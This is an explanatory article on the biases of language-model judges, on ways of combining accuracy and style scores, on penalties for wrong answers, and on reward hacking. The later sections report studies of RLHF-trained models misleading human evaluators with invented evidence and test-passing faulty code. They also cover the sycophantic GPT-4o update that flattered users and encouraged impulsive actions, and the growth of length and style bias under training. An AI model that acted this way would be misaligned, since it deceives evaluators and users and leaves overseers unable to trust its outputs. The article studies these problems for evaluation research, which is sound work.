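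To check the judge's scores independently, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety into SOS-Bench, in which every question has a known answer. After a Llama model was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, its score from the judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its safety score on SOS-Bench also rose, from 43.9 to 48.9, but its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, so the judge's higher score reflected some real improvement but not greater knowledge.

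### Criteria that move together

Feuer returned to the five-part rubric in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025). Across four judges, the average rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, a result the team calls factor collapse. If scores for correctness and style nearly always rise and fall together, a developer who publishes both is reporting nearly the same measurement twice.

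They also tested whether the five scores account for the verdict. If *o* is the overall verdict and *f*₁ to *f*₅ are the scores, they fitted

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

along with a version that adds squares and products of the scores. The error ε is the part of the verdict that the rubric doesn't explain. It made up 26% of the variation for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons before it answers. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without.

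Some of this variation may be legitimate. The judge's instructions were to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, and a formula with fixed weights can't capture this if the judge gives correctness more weight in medicine than in poetry. But this is unlikely to account for 90%. Once Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings for whole models, the five scores explained almost all the differences. Averaging over hundreds of questions had hidden the unexplained part, and it may have done the same in the earlier experiment that found a correlation of 0.999.

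Asking about one criterion at a time changed the scores considerably but not the models' ranking. This is a discouraging result for making a separate call for each criterion, which had improved GPT-4's accuracy ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment.

### The same content with and without formatting

A cleaner way to measure style bias is to give a judge two versions of one answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with 50 answers, each written once as plain prose and once in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. Five judges saw every pair in both orders. Style bias is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for prose, so it is 0 for a judge that picks both versions equally often and 1 for a judge that always picks markdown.

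The length bias in the table is a similar figure from another 50 pairs, in which one version was a longer rewrite meant to add no new facts. A positive value means the judge preferred the longer version.

| Judge | Style bias | Markdown chosen in the human study's pairs (%) | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 97 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 90 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 83 | −0.12 |
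| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 73 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 53 | −0.04 |

According to one list of findings in the paper, all five judges preferred shorter answers. This conflicts with the corrected figures above, which are based on each answer's actual length rather than its position. When one answer was a shortened copy that lacked content, every judge picked the complete one at least 88% of the time.

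To find out whether markdown is easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time and agreed on just over half the pairs, so people don't seem to care much. With only two annotators, the margin of error is about 13 points. Four of the five judges still exceeded the human rate by more than that, though Llama did so only narrowly. Readability may explain part of the judges' preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, where lists and headings help, but Claude had no preference in creative writing.

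The measured bias also depends on the texts. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, asked judges which of two answers, identical except for a bullet point in front of one, was more faithful to a source. For answers of one or two words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the bullet 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish. For Turkish answers of 16 words or more, it chose the bullet 81% of the time. GLM-5.2 chose the bullet less often for longer answers, dropping from about 90% to 65%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose it. Another model had written the longer answers, and the two versions always appeared in the same order, so length may not fully explain these differences. Even so, a single figure for a judge's style bias may not hold for texts of a different length.

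Ballı noticed this only after finding a fault in the test. A setting had cut one model's made-up wrong answers to about two words each. The fault also made GLM look 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English, and this false result persisted in a sample ten times as large and in a controlled experiment. Ballı found the cause by reading the raw answers. Bias studies often rely on test items written by models, so somebody should read a sample of them before trusting the percentages.

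### Better prompts

Soumik also tried several ways to improve the judges. One prompt supplied a rubric with five criteria, and another required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. A third method asked for a verdict with the two answers in each order and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. The combined method used all three. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human preferences on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench.

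| Judge | Plain prompt (%) | Rubric (%) | Reasoning (%) | Order swap (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |

With 20 comparisons, a few will look like improvements by luck, so Soumik applied a stricter standard of significance. The combined method's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash met it. Claude's gain from reasoning met it in the main analysis but not in a simpler paired test, which is probably why the paper sometimes reports that three gains met the standard and sometimes two. Gemini Flash's gain from the order swap and Llama's from the combined method were significant only by the usual standard. The rubric alone never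 made a significant difference.

A judge's agreement with people and its ability to ignore style sometimes moved in opposite directions. The combined method gave Claude its largest gain in agreement but raised its style bias from 0.68 to 0.73. It also raised GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to 0.28. Reasoning alone reduced style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, but most of it remained.

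Reasoning also helped most on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. Claude's accuracy there rose from 74% to 87%. The order swap lowered the accuracy of Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama by 6.5 to 11.1 points, partly because of the scoring. If a judge contradicts itself when the order changes, it gets a tie, which counts as wrong. With a single order, that judge would be right about half the time by luck.

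None of these methods involved telling the judge to disregard formatting, although Soumik suggests doing so. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, came closer with SciStyleBench, a test built from 600 research ideas from conference papers. A model rewrote each idea in 15 ways. Some versions changed only the presentation, such as by adding grand claims or confidence, while others removed substance, added a flaw or supplied more detail. Human checkers found that about 93% of a sample of the style rewrites kept the original substance.

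Ji and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one instructing the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring. In the table, the style shift is the average difference between a restyled idea's score and the score of a plain paraphrase of it. The last two columns show how often a judge scored a solid idea in plain words above a weak one in persuasive words. All figures are averages over three settings that differed in the background literature given to the judge.

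| Judge | Style shift, ordinary prompt | Style shift, style prompt | Solid idea wins, ordinary prompt (%) | Solid idea wins, style prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 90 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.78 | 12 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 57 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 63 | 59 |

Ji and colleagues conclude from a closer study of the smallest Qwen model that prompting is not enough, but the full results are more mixed. With the style prompt, the larger Qwen model chose the solid idea much more often, even though style also affected its scores more. Both could happen if the prompt made the model use a wider range of scores, because there would be fewer ties, which count as losses in this test. Averaged over the four judges, the solid idea's win rate rose only from 55% to 57%.

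Judges did much better with warnings from a separate model trained to spot style. The warnings described how an idea was presented, how far this was from neutral, and what to discount. The solid idea then won 90% of the time, and the average style shift fell from 0.57 to 0.50. When the warnings came from a strong model not trained for this task, the solid idea won 85% of the time but the shift rose to 1.00, which suggests that the judges overcorrected. The trained model may have learned the particular styles in the test, so it might do worse on others.

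### People have the same difficulty

Human raters don't reliably separate style from accuracy either. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark specific kinds of error in models' answers and another group rate the answers' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

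The workers also had trouble judging one kind of error at a time. To check their attention, some of the answers they were given were ones the same model had written for a different question. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, and the workers were told to judge facts regardless of the question. They still reported more factual errors in the irrelevant answers, perhaps because they had already decided the answers were bad.

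In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models sound either authoritative or unsure. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found that the crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. The workers reported more errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores.

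This is fairly strong evidence that a confident tone makes errors harder for people to notice. But the researchers knew what they expected to find when they did their own checking, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so the experiment changed content as well as tone. Replacing a judge with crowd workers therefore doesn't solve the problem, at least if the workers don't look up the facts.

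### Judges of late 2026

Most of the judges above are now old, and newer ones do better in some ways. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested two Claude models (Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. The prompt told the models to ignore the answers' order and length. Because verdicts can vary at random, the researchers sent each original prompt twice and counted only the changes in excess of those that repetition alone produced.

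Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for the five new judges, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o under the same instructions. Padding no longer helped an answer, and all five new judges marked down the better answer when it was padded. This goes against the instruction to ignore length, but the prompt also asked them to judge quality, and padding can make an answer less clear.

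Emotional tone still changed the new judges' verdicts about as much as it had changed the older judges'. In the tests that added padding or rewrote an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the new judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. But the prompt never mentioned tone, so these results don't show whether the judges could ignore it if asked. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, so the rewriting may also have made some answers less clear.

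The new judges also marked down a good answer if it came with an invented citation, which may be sensible. But in an experiment by Feuer and colleagues, a GPT-4o mini judge had also marked down answers with genuine references. Adding the references cut a model's score by about half, and the judge often called them unnecessary.

Other 2026 studies also find that stronger judges are less biased, though not free of bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the measured bias toward padded answers was 0.55 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for MiniMax models. MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model from early 2025, was highly susceptible to several of them.

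The cheapest judges do even worse. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and typically cost about a thirty-seventh as much. Order and tone swayed all eight. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

These tests do little to measure whether a judge prefers true answers. In the set used for padding and tone, both answers to each question reach the correct result, and the "worse" one is only less clear and coherent. A judge could do well on these tests and still prefer a well-written false answer to a true one.

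### Varying truth and style separately

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing so far to a direct test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. They built answers from a stock of true and false statements and measured each answer's quality by how many of each it contained. Independently of quality, they added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers. Fifteen judges, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the answers in pairs.

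Cheap judges strongly preferred the elaborate versions, and GPT-4o mini chose them in every pair with equal content. The strongest judges showed no such bias. But the test covers only one kind of elaboration on simple factual questions. Because it compares judges rather than instructions, it also can't show whether telling a judge to ignore style made any difference.

Xu and colleagues also explain why ordinary comparisons can't measure this kind of bias. Suppose the chance that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

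P(a beats b) = logistic(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is plain, *c* is how much the judge favors elaboration, and κ is how much it favors the answer it sees first. If an elaborate answer wins often, its quality could be 3 with *c* at 0, or 2 with *c* at 1. The formula predicts the same verdicts in both cases, so more comparisons can't distinguish them. An analyst who reports a value for *c* has therefore assumed something about quality, usually that elaborate answers are no better than plain ones.

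Showing the judge the same content in both styles solves this. Quality is then equal, so any preference between the two versions must come from *c*.

An experiment to settle whether instructions work would have to vary an answer's truth, its style and the judge's prompt independently. The question about Marie Curie would need four answers, two with the right date and two with the wrong one, each pair having a plain and a polished version. People would first check that the polished versions add no facts and are no clearer than the plain ones. Judges from late 2026 would then compare the answers in both orders, once with a prompt that doesn't mention style and once with one that tells them to ignore formatting, length and tone.

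Suppose a judge picks the right date in 90% of cases when both answers are plain, but in only 70% when the wrong answer is polished. The polish lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. If telling the judge to ignore style brings the second figure back to 90%, the instruction works for that judge and that kind of question. If the figure stays near 70%, developers need to hide the style or check the facts separately. If a judge scores only 60% even when both answers are plain, no instruction about style will make its accuracy scores reliable, because it lacks the information needed to pick the right date.

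## How should separate scores be combined?

Even when a developer has trustworthy separate scores for accuracy and style, most leaderboard readers want a single ranking. The easiest way to produce one is to average the two scores, but style can then determine the ranking even if the stated weights are equal.

### Effective weight

Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, distinguish the weight that a test's makers state from its effective weight, which is the share of the variation in the total that one component causes. If the total is T = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, where *X* is a score and *w* its stated weight, then

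effective weight of X₁ = Cov(w₁X₁, T) / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the total, or its standard deviation squared, and the covariance on top measures how closely the weighted component and the total rise and fall together. When the two scores are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to

w₁²σ₁² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²)

where σ is a score's standard deviation across the models. Suppose that this is 20 points for style and 5 for accuracy. With equal stated weights, style's effective weight is 400 / (400 + 25), or about 94%. Accuracy's is 6%, although the leaderboard says 50%. To make the effective weights equal, the developer would have to give accuracy a stated weight of 80% and style 20%.

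Accuracy and style are often correlated, which makes their shares ambiguous. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component has an unambiguous contribution only if the components are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 in the example, accuracy's share would be 4% if style got the credit for everything the two have in common, and 43% if accuracy did. The covariance formula gives 14%.

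Published totals can have the same problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. According to the machine-learning researcher Raschka, one of them, a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, contributes 10% of the index for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. On an earlier version of that test, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26% (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). If the index used these raw percentages, Haiku would lose 2.3 points to GPT-5 on accuracy but gain 2.75 on hallucination. Hallucination would affect the comparison more than accuracy despite having half the stated weight, because these two models differ more on it.

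### Four rules for one pair of models

Suppose one model scores 92 for accuracy and 55 for style, and another scores 82 and 85. The leaderboard averages are 85 for accuracy and 70 for style, with the same standard deviations as before.

| Rule | Accurate model | Polished model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73.5 | 83.5 | Polished |
| Standardised average | 0.325 | 0.075 | Accurate |
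| Gate at 90% accuracy | Passes | Fails | Accurate |
| No total | 92 and 55 | 82 and 85 | The reader decides |

The plain average favours the polished model by 10 points, although it gives 18 wrong answers in 100 and the accurate model gives 8. Averaging rewards developers for improving whichever score is easiest to raise, and adding headings is easier than making a model more knowledgeable. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the developer reported style out of 10 instead of 100, the accurate model would win.

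A standardised average first converts each score into standard deviations above or below the mean. The accurate model is 1.4 above on accuracy and 0.75 below on style, which averages to 0.325. This puts the scores on a common scale and rewards a model for standing out from the others. But a point of accuracy counts as much as four points of style only because these models differ less in accuracy, regardless of what users need. Two models can also swap places when neither has changed. If several weak models joined the leaderboard and raised the standard deviation of accuracy from 5 to 10, the polished model would overtake the accurate one.

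A gate is a minimum score on one quality that a model must reach before any other quality counts. Here only the accurate model passes, and it would then be ranked on style against any others that pass. A gate is suitable when good presentation can't make up for errors. Google's FACTS tests apply one to individual answers, which must pass on both coverage and contradiction. Artificial Analysis also uses a gate in its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit, according to the list of tests beside Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

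Above the gate, however, extra accuracy doesn't affect the ranking. A model with 91% accuracy and a style score of 80 would beat one with 99% and 75. Luck also affects which models near the gate pass. On a test of 500 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 91% would score below 90% about 19% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 89% would reach 90% about 26% of the time. The accurate model in the earlier example is safer, but with only 100 questions it would still fail about 18% of the time. A developer can ask more questions, or label models close to the gate as undecided. Raising the gate to about 92% on the 500-question test would exclude nearly all models whose true accuracy is below 90%, but it would also fail many whose true accuracy is above it.

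Without a total, neither model wins, because each is better at something. Reporting the scores separately rewards improvement on either one and leaves the trade-off to people who know what they need. Artificial Analysis does this with AA-PersonalityBench, a separate test of how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. It has 30 judged traits and 21 measured characteristics. With so many scores, almost any developer can find one to advertise. Readers in a hurry may also add up the scores themselves, which is equivalent to taking a plain average without checking the weights.

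### Looking more precise by saying less

Scores for substance alone can also be hard to combine, because a model can make fewer mistakes by answering fewer questions. The F1@K formula counters this in long answers by also counting supported claims. In short-answer tests, the same problem arises when a model abstains, or declines to answer.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much abstention can matter. The first two columns of figures below come from the GPT-5 system card, for models without web access, and the other columns are calculated from them. A correct answer gains one point, an abstention scores 0, and a penalty of 1 means a wrong answer loses one point.

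| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 15 | −65 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |

OpenAI found that o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, because it almost never abstained. If a correct answer earns one point, deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

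Looking only at errors would be just as misleading, since a model that never answers makes none. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can't store many facts, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question.

### The case for penalising wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that accuracy scores encourage models to make things up. They compare a model to a student in an exam that gives no marks for a blank and deducts none for a wrong answer. The student should answer every question, since a guess may gain a mark. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed worked this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge scores replies out of 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than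 a fair answer with factual errors.

Better models won't remove the incentive, because some questions have no answer a model could find. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes this point and adds that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

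p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. With no penalty it is 0, so guessing always pays. A penalty of 1 makes it 50%, a penalty of 3 makes it 75% and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%. (The 2025 paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Teachers and researchers have used such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They also propose doing this in the main benchmarks, since a few hallucination tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

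In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating the rule. They ran SimpleQA again on gpt-5-thinking-mini (GPT-5-mini) and o4-mini. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions and o4-mini on 20.6%. When each question came with an instruction to give a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and was right on 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, which shows that it had scored lower before because it left more questions unanswered, not because it had less knowledge.

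They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four models. The model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows average scores per question for two of the four.

| Model and method | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, answering twice | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
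| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, answering twice | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The method lowers accuracy (the first column), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the method helps both models whether or not the question states the rule. Stating the rule also helps without the method, and it helps GPT-5 a good deal.

But the models didn't follow the rule well. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows what a score would reward, but not that developers would change their models in response, or that accuracy scores caused today's hallucinations.

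### Objections to a fixed penalty

A single penalty counts all errors equally, whether the model gets a drug dose or a middle name wrong. The choice of penalty also affects the ranking. In the SimpleQA table, gpt-5-thinking is well ahead of its smaller version with a penalty of 1 but behind it with a penalty of 3. The order changes at about 2.4, and we can't tell from the data whether the right penalty is above or below that. Telling models the penalty in advance partly addresses this problem, since gpt-5-thinking might have abstained more often if it had been told that each error would lose three points.

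Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model might therefore learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty. A test with a stated penalty doesn't measure the more useful skill of judging how serious an error would be without being told. Many replies also don't fit any of the three outcomes. "Probably 1903, but check" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention, and a long answer can be mostly right with one serious mistake.

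Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that the theory conflates producing fluent language with producing valid statements. Even if Abbott is right about where hallucinations come from, the break-even calculation holds, because it depends only on the scoring rule and the chance of being correct.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience puts a penalty into practice. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the original test had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without web access, and a judge marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

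100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions)

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and the break-even confidence is 50%. The instructions tell models that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but they don't mention the size of the penalty. A model that is 40% sure therefore can't tell whether it should guess.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. On the current version, Artificial Analysis puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67 points and an accuracy of 79%. The improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Models also show little sign of having memorised the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

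A model can score high even if it often answers when it should abstain. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and score of 67 imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, a share the benchmark calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4%. If, for illustration, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would score about 58 with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer and 55 with a penalty of 3, while Claude Fable 5.2 would drop from 67 to about 43. A larger penalty might therefore change which model leads.

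The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after launch, with 13 points and 53% accuracy, 14 percentage points above Grok 4. Those figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2025) had attributed the positions of Anthropic's models to a low hallucination rate and those of OpenAI's and xAI's models to accuracy, a difference that readers can see only in the separate scores.

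A model that never answered would score 0, which would have placed it fourth at launch. Jackson and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty to 0.5 in a future version. That would lower the break-even confidence to 33% and make never answering less competitive, but it would also reward more guessing. Their objection to their own rule is less pressing now that scores have risen, because a model that never answered would be far behind the leaders.

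"Hallucination rate" also has more than one definition. OpenAI's figure for SimpleQA is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, while AA-Omniscience calculates the share after excluding the questions the model answers correctly. Under the second definition, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be about 99% instead of 75%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 33% instead of 26%.

### Which total predicts what happens to users?

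We can calculate what each rule rewards, but not what a rule should reward. Jackson and colleagues say their index reflects a model's expected usefulness, but they tested models, not users. The best evidence for a rule would be that its total predicts benefit and harm better than the totals from other rules do.

Researchers could test this by giving people real tasks, such as checking a benefit entitlement or fixing a program, and assigning each person one of many models at random. They would record whether each person got the right result, how long it took and how serious any mistakes were. They could then check which combined score, calculated beforehand from the models' test scores, best predicted the results on new tasks. The answer would probably differ by field. A gate may work best for medicine and an average for drafting emails.

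Such a study would also put a value on style. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 unit and a wrong one does 3 units of harm. Per 100 answers, the accurate model in the earlier example is worth 92 − 3 × 8, or 68 units, and the polished one 82 − 3 × 18, or 28. To make up the difference, the polished model's better style would have to add 0.4 units to every answer. That seems a lot for clearer headings, but it may be realistic when users can't follow the plainer answer at all.

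Averaging the style and substance scores assumes that good style is worth the same whether an answer is right or wrong. But if polish makes people more likely to act on a wrong answer, it adds to the harm, and a higher style score should lower that answer's total. Researchers should therefore measure the value of style separately for right and wrong answers, by randomly varying how the answers are presented.

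## Does the separation last when models are trained on the scores?

A developer with a good measure of accuracy will want to use it to improve models as well as rank them, usually through reinforcement learning. The model answers many prompts, a grader gives each answer a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader that ranks models well can still fail when its scores are used as rewards, because training pushes the model towards whatever the grader overvalues.

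*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

When scores are used to rank models, their noise averages out, and a bias does little harm if it affects all the models about equally. But training on the scores rewards a model as much for an extra point from bias as for an extra point from quality. The paper defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training.

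A small bias can grow a great deal. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the best a model can then do:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model writes a plain answer 90% of the time and an equally accurate polished one 10% of the time, and the grader gives the polished one an extra half point out of 10. In a ranking, this adds only 0.05 points to the model's average. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the polished answer by e^5, or about 148, so the model would write it 94% of the time. Real training moves towards this optimum but stops short of it.

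### How much of the reward was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect for length. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) and artificial pairs of conversational replies (RLCD). In each case the grader was a reward model, which learns from such preferences to predict which answer people would choose.

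To separate length from everything else, they grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates below are against the original model, as judged by language models imitating human raters.

| Data | Average length, before and after (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length (%) | Win rate, learned reward (%) | Win rate, length-only reward (%) |
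|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2 | 58 | 56 |
| Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27 | 63 | 64 |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. Length explained less of the gain on Stack Exchange, partly because answers there were already close to the length limit.

The length-only reward did as well as the learned one, but it may have taught the models more than length. On WebGPT, the answers it produced averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of just 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add description instead.

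### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how people judge the answers of a model trained on human approval. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators, who could run their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

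One reward for the reading task came from Chatbot Arena votes and another from human ratings made without a time limit. The reward for programming was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training (%) | Wrong answers approved after training (%) |
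|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Reading, untimed ratings | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' correctness barely changed. When the reward came from untimed ratings, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

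When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the evaluators had strict time limits, so experts with several hours would probably catch more of the errors, though most people who rate chatbot answers don't spend that long.

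OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says had 500 million weekly users at the time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

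The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

The trial was a weak check because its measures included the same thumbs ratings that OpenAI had added to the reward. It could show that training had pleased users, but not that this was the right goal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when trial results look good.

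### Taking length out of the reward

One remedy is to separate style from substance inside the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) gives the model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict human preferences, while an extra term in training pushes length into its own head by minimising

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

where ρ is the correlation. The developer then discards the length head and uses only the quality head as the reward.

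The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and it predicted preferences with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. In a small study, college students preferred answers from models trained with the quality head over answers of similar length from models trained with the ordinary reward.

The quality head was still biased towards longer answers, despite its near-zero correlation with length. When people preferred the shorter of two answers, it agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary model. These figures imply that it chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for people. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a later method that had the lowest correlation with length of those compared, but the correlation was still 0.468 on the paper's test.

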